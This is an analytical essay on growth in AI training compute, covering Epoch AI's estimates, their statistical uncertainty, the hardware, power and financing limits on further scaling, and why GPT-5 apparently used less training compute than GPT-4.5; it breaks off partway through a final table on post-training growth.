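For frontier models, a straight line fit the data worse than lines with a break, which had a lower BIC in every resampling. This agrees with Lohn's finding, even though Epoch AI defined the largest models differently. The date of the break is uncertain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019, and so is the growth rate after it.

Much of this uncertainty comes from two game-playing programs released in 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. According to Rahman and colleagues, they were the first models above 1e23 FLOP and used more than ten times as much compute as any model before them. Two very high points in the middle of a graph make the trend look steeper before them and flatter after them. Epoch AI left both out of its preferred fit because most of their compute had gone into simulating games to generate training data, which was unusual for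 machine learning. But it also published results with them included:

| Frontier models after the break | Line that bends | Line that bends and jumps |
|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and Zero | 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) | 4.4× (3.7 to 5.3) |
| Without them | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) | 4.8× (3.8 to 6.0) |

Growth of 4.2× a year is therefore one of four defensible estimates. Over five years, growth of 3.3× a year multiplies compute by about 390, and growth of 4.8× a year multiplies it by about 2,500.

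The case for leaving out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master has weakened since 2024. Generating data through reinforcement learning is now a normal part of training language models, so a consistent count would probably include it for game-playing programs too. But in a later list, Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4e20, hundreds of times lower than the earlier figures. The new figures may exclude the simulated games. At 6.5e20 FLOP, AlphaGo Zero would have been only the fifth-largest notable model of its time.

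The slowdown does not depend on AlphaGo, however. The largest model on the same list before the release of AlphaGo Zero is GNMT, a translation system Google published in September 2016, listed at 6.6e21 FLOP. The compute used in the largest training run grew about 11× a year from AlexNet to GNMT, 2.9× a year from GNMT to GPT-3, and 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. These rates are rough, partly because GNMT's compute is a guess. OpenAI had reached almost the same figure by taking the compute for a smaller version of the system and multiplying it by about 32, a compromise between 10 and 100. Even if GNMT had used only a third as much compute, growth would still have been slower after it than before.

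The cause of the break matters for forecasting. If training runs were becoming too expensive, as Lohn thought, growth should have kept slowing as they got larger. Epoch AI suggested that the slowdown was a one-off. In its view, researchers before 2018 were running experiments that were small for the available hardware, so they could scale up quickly once they saw that deep learning worked. Going beyond about 1e22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed to the rate at which companies could build them. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation, but the largest later runs fit it fairly well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest known training run grew 3.9× a year, with no sign of the continued slowing that Lohn's explanation implies.

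### Language models and the choice of list

The 9.5× rate for notable language models is about twice most of the others. Epoch AI had only 21 compute estimates for language models from before June 2017, so it measured the rate from that month, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

The study interprets this rate as language models catching up with the rest of the field. GPT-1, released in June 2018, used 1.8e19 FLOP. A month earlier, the image-recognition model ResNeXt-101 had used 8.7e21 FLOP, almost 500 times as much. Two years later, GPT-3 used more compute than any image model. Training compute for one kind of model can grow faster than for the field's largest models only until it catches up, after which both grow at the same rate. If this interpretation is right, growth for the largest language models should have slowed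 around the time of GPT-3, and Epoch AI found a break in mid-2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Growth after the break was 5.0× a year, or 6.7× if the fitted trend can jump at the break as well as change slope.

Starting the trend in June 2017 exaggerates the effect, though, because it leaves out GNMT. GNMT, also a language model by Epoch AI's classification, used more compute in 2016 than any other notable model up to then. Without it, language models look further behind than they were.

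Epoch AI defines frontier models using a running top ten by training compute. It tried every cut-off from 5 to 20, and the growth rate since 2010 stayed between 5.2× and 5.4× a year, so the exact cut-off hardly matters as long as the ranking is a running one.

The growth estimate does change with the kind of rule used to select large-scale models. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published around the same time. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives 3.7× a year, with an interval of 3.4 to 4.0. The top-ten rule gives 5.3×, with an interval of 4.9 to 5.7. The intervals don't overlap, although the rules are meant to identify much the same group of models. Epoch AI now prefers the top-ten rule because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers.

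The top-ten rule may also bias the early years of the trend. The 2022 database had only 19 models from before 2010. If the newer database also had few, an ordinary academic model released in 2010 could easily have ranked in the top ten, which would lower the starting point of the frontier trend and make it steeper. This is another reason to give more weight to the rates after 2018 than to the 5.3× for the whole period.

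### Projecting from GPT-3

Epoch AI tested its range by projecting forward from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and to Gemini Ultra, which had the highest compute estimate of any model in May 2024. Gemini Ultra came out three and a half years after GPT-3, so growth of 4× a year gives 3e23 × 4^3.5 = 3.8e25 FLOP. Grok 4 came out after the study and can serve as a newer test.

| Model | Years since GPT-3 | Projected at 4× | Projected at 5× | Epoch AI's estimate |
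|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.8 | 1.5e25 | 2.7e25 | 2e25 |
| Gemini Ultra | 3.5 | 3.8e25 | 8.4e25 | 5e25 |
| Grok 4 | 5.1 | 3.5e26 | 1.1e27 | 5e26 |

All three estimates fall within the projected range, and the two later ones are closer to the 4× projection. Only Grok 4 can be used to test the projection, because the study's data already included the other two models. But Grok 4 is a single model, and its compute is an outside estimate.

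When Epoch AI repeated its analysis with only the models released before June 2020, it got growth of 3.2× a year for notable models (2.7 to 3.8) and 6.9× for frontier models (5.9 to 8.0). It concluded that a forecaster at the time would have used a rate between 3× and 7×, a wider range than the current 4× to 5×. At those rates, the largest model would have used between 6.5e24 and 7e25 FLOP in March 2023, and between 1.4e25 and 2.7e26 FLOP in December 2023. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall inside these ranges, but the ranges are wide, with the top of the second 19 times the bottom.

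The later intervals may also fail to predict future growth, as the ones from before June 2020 did. Those two 90% intervals each described the past growth of one list fairly precisely, but from GPT-3 to GPT-4 the largest training runs grew by about 4.5× a year, which is outside both.

### The current rate and the last two years

Epoch AI's dashboard currently shows training compute growing 5× a year, based on language models released since 2020 that ranked among the top five by compute. The latest published 90% interval for this rate, in an overview of Epoch AI's research, is 4× to 6×.

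Epoch AI has also updated the rate for notable models, using data on 428 models released between 2010 and September 2025. The regression gives 4.7× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2, although Epoch AI's summary of the same analysis gives 4.4×. Both are a little above the 4.1× of the 2024 study. The increase could come from faster growth, revised estimates or a shortage of figures for small recent models. The release date accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, so the growth rate describes the average well but is of little use for estimating any single model's compute. For example, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used more than 7,000 times as much compute as Eagle 2, a vision model that Nvidia and several universities had released a month earlier.

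A rate fitted to six years of data is also an average over time. Suppose developers release models at an even pace for six years, and growth changes after the fourth. The fitted line then combines the two growth rates as follows:

log(fitted rate) = 0.74 × log(rate in first four years) + 0.26 × log(rate in last two years)

The last two years make up a third of the period but carry only about a quarter of the weight in the estimated growth rate, because a change in growth near the end has little time to move later models away from the old trend.

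| Growth in first four years | Growth in last two years | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 5× | 5.0× |
| 6× | 3× | 5.0× |
| 4× | 9× | 4.9× |
| 5× | 2× | 3.9× |
| 5× | none | 3.3× |

A fitted rate of 5× is compatible with steady growth, with growth that recently halved, and with growth that recently doubled. An interval of 4× to 6× would count against a complete stop after four years of 5× growth. Telling the other cases apart would require looking at the last two years separately, and there are too few models for that. When Epoch AI fitted a line to the notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, it got 4.4× a year with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Over two years, compute would roughly double at the low end of that interval and grow about 140-fold at the high end.

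The data behind the current rate may not cover all of the last two years. If training compute had grown 5× a year from the start of 2020, it would have reached the dashboard's total of 10,000-fold growth in late 2025 and about 60,000-fold growth by November 2026. The rate therefore seems to rest mostly on models released up to 2025, though the 10,000 is a round number.

There is little public evidence about growth since Grok 4. Growth of 4× to 6× a year from that model would have produced a training run of 2e27 to 3e27 FLOP by July 2026, and no model has a public estimate near that. The rate of 5× a year doesn't show whether growth has slowed or the largest runs are undisclosed, because a model without a compute estimate doesn't affect the fitted line.

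## What drives the growth, and how long can it last?

No training run larger than Grok 4's has a public compute estimate, but outsiders can observe much of the hardware, money and electricity that large runs need. Developers increase training compute by using more chips, faster chips and longer runs, each of which has limits.

### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for frontier models released since 2018:

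| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | 0.525 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | 0.425 | 33% |

Training compute is the product of these factors, so their growth rates multiply: 1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 = 3.65. Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition, which makes it possible to divide the growth into shares:

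ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 = 0.344 + 0.525 + 0.425 = 1.294

Each factor's share is its own logarithm divided by the total. For the number of chips, that is 0.525 / 1.294, or 41%. (The rounded shares add up to 101%.)

The three trends multiply to 3.65× a year, a little below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly. Developers may disclose a model's run length but not its number of chips, or the reverse, so each trend covers a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year, and its difference from the direct measurement was not statistically significant. Better utilization may also have contributed, growing about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with an estimate. Including it would lift 3.65× to 4.0×, but Epoch AI left it out because it considered the sample too small.

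The number of chips contributed 48% of the growth among models that ranked in the top five at release, compared with 40% among those in the top ten.

### What the growth costs

Developers pay for chips by the hour, directly or indirectly. Growth in the number of chips and the length of runs implies that chip-hours grew 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6× a year. Costs rose at about the same pace. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of a frontier training run had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They counted energy and the part of the hardware's value that the run used up. Using cloud rental prices instead, they got 2.6×. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to guess, raised the 2.4× figure to 2.9×.

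Buying the hardware costs far more than using it for one training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, but that buying the chips and servers cost about $800 million. Somebody has to pay that larger sum before training starts, even if the hardware is later useful for other things.

More recent estimates of cost growth are higher. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, gave a rate equivalent to 2.8× a year for the largest models, and Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives 3.5×. The dashboard's other figures allow a check. If training compute grows 5× a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, costs should grow

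5 / 1.49 = 3.4× a year

This is close to 3.5×, although the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price trend in 2023. Performance per dollar has also improved unevenly, hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

On these figures, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute on a log scale, and cheaper computing accounts for the rest. If spending per run stopped growing, training compute would grow only about 1.5× a year.

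Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. According to a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's database, the record cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to around $400 million. Growth of 2.4× a year would have brought it to about $740 million by then. The shortfall may only reflect missing estimates for the most expensive recent runs.

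### How long a run can last

Developers can't keep lengthening their runs, because chips and training methods improve while a run is under way. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model on a fixed date. Starting a month earlier gives an extra month of computing, but the developer has to commit to older chips and methods. If L is the run's length in years and g is the combined rate of improvement, the useful compute is proportional to

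L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make a given amount of compute 3 times as effective each year, and that hardware performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.35 each year. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and L = 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A run longer than that would produce a worse model than a shorter one that started later.

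Training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, compared with 1.53× for frontier models since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that this trend will reach the ceiling in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The interval is wide largely because estimates of algorithmic progress vary. The formula would give a ceiling of less than six months if algorithms improved 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, and twelve months if they improved 2× a year, the bottom.

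Once runs stop getting longer, growth of 5× a year would fall to 5 / 1.4 = 3.6×, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. They can do this partly by adding new chips during a run. But growth would then depend more on the supply of chips, electricity and money.

### Power, chips and data

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether growth of 4× a year was technically feasible to the end of the decade. It concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would likely be possible by 2030. The estimates for the separate limits were:

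| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient by 2030, the switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency, and runs to last 3 times as long. The required power would rise by a factor of 5,000 / 24, or about 200, to roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centers together drew about 20 gigawatts in 2024.

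Since few places can supply 6 gigawatts, a developer might divide the run among several sites. The sites must exchange updates after each batch of training data, which would take at least 110 milliseconds on a network spanning the United States. A 300-day run would still have time for 240 million updates, so distance is not a serious obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that US data centers would have about 30 gigawatts available for AI in 2030, and that the best-supplied company could use about 8 gigawatts of it for one run.

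Electricity is also affordable compared with chips. Epoch AI estimated that building and running the power supply would cost about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. Delays are a bigger problem than cost. New transmission lines take about ten years, connecting a power plant to the US grid had recently taken five on average, and large transformers can take two years to arrive.

The tightest limits on chip supply were the packaging that joins processors to memory and the production of memory. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide it. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could obtain at most a fifth of the world's supply, the total would have to reach about 100 million.

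The data limit depends on how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. Under a widely used rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, model size and training text should grow in proportion. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the public web had about 500 trillion, not counting duplicates. Training on all of it would use about 30 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would also need 30 times as many parameters, so training would take 900 times as much compute, or up to 8e28 FLOP. If compute grew 4× a year, developers would reach that point in about five years. Images, audio, video and AI-generated text could extend the supply.

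Repeating the same text helps less than adding new text. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on these limits, argues that huge datasets already contain many near-repetitions, so repeating them several more times would teach a model little. Another replies that standard scaling laws already account for this, because they predict small improvements from large increases in data. Reinforcement learning makes the data limit harder to estimate, since the model generates its own training material.

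The last limit is that some steps in training must happen in sequence. A model's layers have to run one after another, and each batch must finish before the next begins. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but increasing the batch size beyond a certain point helps little. This limit would stop growth only well above 2e29 FLOP.

### What has happened since 2024

Chip production has grown faster than the study required. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6× in the latest year. At that pace, the total would pass 100 million in autumn 2027.

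Power supply is also keeping up so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites were close to 1 gigawatt in November 2026, so at that pace one would reach 6 gigawatts in early 2029. Epoch AI's summary of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had projected that the largest cluster in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

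Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster than its power use because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that this capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. It expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, to have 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July. By November the estimate was 1.5 million.

At 40% utilization, 1.5 million H100s could perform about 5e27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest training runs had grown 5× a year since Grok 4, they would have reached about 4e27 FLOP by November 2026. A single site therefore has enough hardware for a training run that keeps up with the trend. That hardware may not have been used for one run, however, since a data center can handle many jobs at once, as Epoch AI notes.

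The study supports continued fast growth, but not 5× a year for the rest of the decade. Starting from Grok 4, the largest run needs to grow only 3.0× a year to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030. At 5× a year, it would reach about 3.5e30 FLOP, which is more than the study's highest estimate of what power supply would allow.

### Lead times

The 2024 study mostly left aside whether anyone would pay for such runs. Edelman and Ho took up this question in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. They argued that investors would not put a trillion dollars into computing all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors would fund a larger system, wait to see how much its models earned, and then decide on the next one. The wait grows with the size of the project:

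| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

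Their best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing about 2.2× a year. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with the delays added.

Edelman and Ho acknowledged that lead times can shrink. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has the money to build. They also thought that each tenfold increase might add only four months to lead times, which they compare with eight months rather than a year. Their argument concerns a company's total computing, so training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another one or two years if companies gave them a larger share.

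Edelman and Ho's estimates of construction times have held up reasonably well. Epoch AI now puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data center at 2.1 years. But Meta's Hyperion, which Edelman and Ho expected in late 2029 or 2030, is now due to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

Their prediction about investors looks weaker so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×, both faster than the 2.2× in the original argument. Investors have not been waiting to see how each generation of data centers performs before funding the next. But the longest delays apply to investments of around $300 billion, so this early evidence is only a weak test of them.

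### Paying for it

Most of the money comes from "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate, has grown about 23%. On these trends, the five companies' combined capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. The combined date moves by about a quarter depending on the starting point and seasonal adjustments.

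The companies could spend more than their cash flow, because they are profitable and can borrow or sell shares. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that by June they had raised $255 billion in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Analysts' forecasts of their spending for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But the companies now depend more on lenders and shareholders, who could lose confidence in AI in less time than it takes to build a power plant.

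The link between spending and chips is simple:

growth in new capacity = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Spending is growing 1.7× a year and performance per dollar 1.49×, so the computing capacity added each year is growing 2.5×. This matches Epoch AI's estimate of growth since 2024 in the computing power of chips sold each quarter. The rate was about 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If spending grew only as fast as operating cash flow, at 1.23× a year, growth in new capacity would fall to 1.8× a year.

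### A growing share of the world's chips

The largest training runs have been growing faster than the world's supply of computing. If a run's compute grows 5× a year and its length grows 1.4×, the capacity it uses must grow

5 / 1.4 = 3.6× a year

*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar figure by comparing the roughly 24,000 A100 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. It puts the growth in a leading training system's computing power at about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55× a year.

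World capacity grew only 2.6× in the latest year, so each top run needs a larger part of it:

3.6 / 2.6 = 1.4× a year

Measured against the world's supply of chips, training runs still have a lot of room to grow. If Grok 4 trained for 100 days at 40% utilization, it needed the equivalent of about 145,000 H100s, or a little over 1% of the chips sold worldwide by mid-2025. That share could grow 1.4× a year for more than a decade before reaching 100%.

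However, no company can put all the world's chips into one run, because it has competitors and also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. If a company keeps using the same fraction of its chips for its largest run, its share of world capacity must also grow 1.4× a year.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives capacity estimates for five leading laboratories at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. They add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's reference estimate for all AI chips in operation was about 16 million, on the assumption that chips take three months to install. The time left before the laboratories would need all of the world's capacity is then:

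| Laboratories | Share at end of 2025 | Years left if runs keep getting longer | Years left if run length stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | 11% | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| All five | 38% | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The times in the last column are shorter because a run of fixed length needs 5× as much capacity each year while world capacity grows 2.6×, so the run's share grows 5 / 2.6 = 1.9× a year. If runs lengthen until May 2027 and then stop lengthening, the five laboratories would need all the world's capacity by early 2028. They would reach that limit sooner if chips take six months to install, because their current share would then be about 51%.

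The calculation assumes that all five laboratories keep up with the trend, but they may not. If only one or two do, the room for growth lasts longer. Epoch AI gives a similar example in which two laboratories that together hold 20% of world capacity grow 4× a year while the total grows 3×. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five years.

Developers can sustain the growth for longer by using a larger fraction of their chips for the largest run. They can also switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which would double chip speed and make up for about two years of the required growth in share. But a developer can make this switch only once, and some already have.

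Demand from users, however, pushes companies to use chips for serving customers instead of training. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens from finished models seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI also reports that the price of renting chips rose about 30% in 2026. A company that moves chips from serving customers to training gives up revenue that it may need for its next data center.

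World chip production could also speed up, but this would be very expensive. If performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, annual spending would have to grow 2.4× a year for new capacity to grow 3.6×. Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Three years of growth at that rate would bring it to nearly $14 trillion a year, more than a tenth of today's world output.

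Once the leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of the world's computing power, their own computing power can grow only as fast as the world's. If it grows 2.6× a year and training runs stay the same length, training compute would still increase about 120-fold in five years, compared with about 3,100-fold at 5× a year.

### Continuation or slowdown

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) predicts that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will likely continue to 2030. It lists a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation and shortages of chips or power among the most credible reasons growth could slow, and automation of AI research among the most credible reasons it could speed up. Projections on the November 2026 dashboard also show the trends continuing through 2030. Several previous limits have been pushed back, which supports this view.

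Other work from the same organisation is less optimistic. According to the May 2026 newsletter on the laboratories' share of compute, continued growth "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". In the next few years, it says, the leading laboratories are likely to grow more slowly, come to dominate the whole AI industry, or both. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the slowdown at about the same time.

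These positions are partly about different things. A run of 2e29 FLOP by 2030 requires growth of only about 3× a year from Grok 4, so it could happen even if growth slowed considerably from 5×. Given the evidence on chips and power, that slower path looks feasible. Growth of 5× a year until 2030 is much harder to defend, because run length, the laboratories' share of world capacity and investors' willingness to pay would all have to keep rising past the points where there is good reason to expect them to level off. A slowdown around 2028 seems more likely than a sudden stop, since existing chips remain useful and new ones keep improving.

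### What a slowdown would do to capability forecasts

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect what AI systems can do. It uses the "time horizon" defined by METR, a group that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon for a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months.

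Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and E is the compute for experiments, the result is

growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of (C + E)

where c is a constant and the growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so that it doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. For compute that had been growing 5× a year, half the growth rate means 2.2× a year, because 2.2 is the square root of 5.

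Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows around 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

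They tested the model by comparing AI models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, whose members were trained with nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute, as the model predicts, but it flattened somewhat at the top. When they allowed for this flattening, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. The size of the delay is therefore very uncertain, even if the model is broadly right.

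The largest assumption is that compute for experiments, rather than researchers' work, limits progress in algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. But the model also assumes that AI systems can't cause a rapid acceleration by improving their own algorithms without more compute. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. If those agents can find better algorithms with fewer experiments, a compute slowdown would delay new capabilities by less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated.

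## How much of a developer's computing does the final training run capture?

A figure for training compute normally covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. It leaves out experiments, abandoned runs and the computing used to serve users. The figure was still a fair guide to which models were best, because developers usually got a better model by making the final run larger. Then in 2025 OpenAI released a flagship model that had probably taken less compute to train than the one before it.

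### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely broke this pattern, although the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 was nevertheless better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

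Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found new post-training techniques for reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

Suppose a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would produce an equally good model, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. These amounts are illustrative. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it estimates cost around $500 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is also rough, because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

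The new techniques also changed where extra compute helped most. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. For the cheaper model in the example, tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, while tripling pre-training would cost another $40 million. A developer short of chips would therefore start with post-training.

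This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't use more, either by applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself or by post-training a smaller model until it had used as much compute. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI ran out of time. Post-training on that scale needs many experiments and specially prepared tasks, and a larger model is slower and more expensive to run. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

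OpenAI was also short of GPUs, the chips used for training. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP, which the old pattern implied for GPT-5, would need at least 200,000. Such a run might have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and for its users. Josh You said this would have been "pretty irresponsible".

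OpenAI may also have wanted to cut costs, since a smaller model is cheaper to run for users. Epoch AI gives this motive less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a smaller one to imitate it, a process called distillation.

All of this was an outside reconstruction, but OpenAI has since published data that support part of it. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text after pre-training. The measure is log-perplexity:

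log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln p

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower value is better. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the values hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a score similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. This is what one would expect if GPT-4.5 had far more pre-training than its immediate successors, and if most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training.

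However, better data or a better design can also lower log-perplexity, so it is not a measure of compute. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text was small. It also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement.

### The largest models and the best models

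GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider slowdown in the growth of training compute. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. That is growth of less than 1.6× a year. At 5× a year, compute would have grown 56-fold over the same period.

Some developers kept the trend in the largest runs going by making them larger, but their models weren't clearly better. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4 without clearly outperforming the best models from other companies. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, who had looked in *Scaling AI* for a slowdown among the largest models, told *Transformer* that xAI had "kind of tried to brute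 force their way to a result".

Progress in capabilities did not slow when growth in the leading models' training compute did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked at four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit used separate trends for reasoning models and other models, in which reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures about equally well.

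So in 2025 the growth rate of the largest runs was a poor guide to the compute behind the best models, and an even worse guide to their capabilities. It still described reasonably well the most compute that any developer was willing to put into one model.

### How fast post-training can grow

Early reasoning models used little reinforcement learning by later standards. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model, with reinforcement learning straight after pre-training, and this stage used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. The estimate of about 20% that Erben and colleagues cite is for DeepSeek-R1, the finished product, which went through more stages. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute roughly tenfold between o1 and o3.

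Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold in a year. Growth like that is possible only while post-training is a small part of the total. Take a model with 100 units of pre-training and 1 unit of post-training, and leave pre-training unchanged:

| Months | Post-training | Total | Growth of the total in four months |
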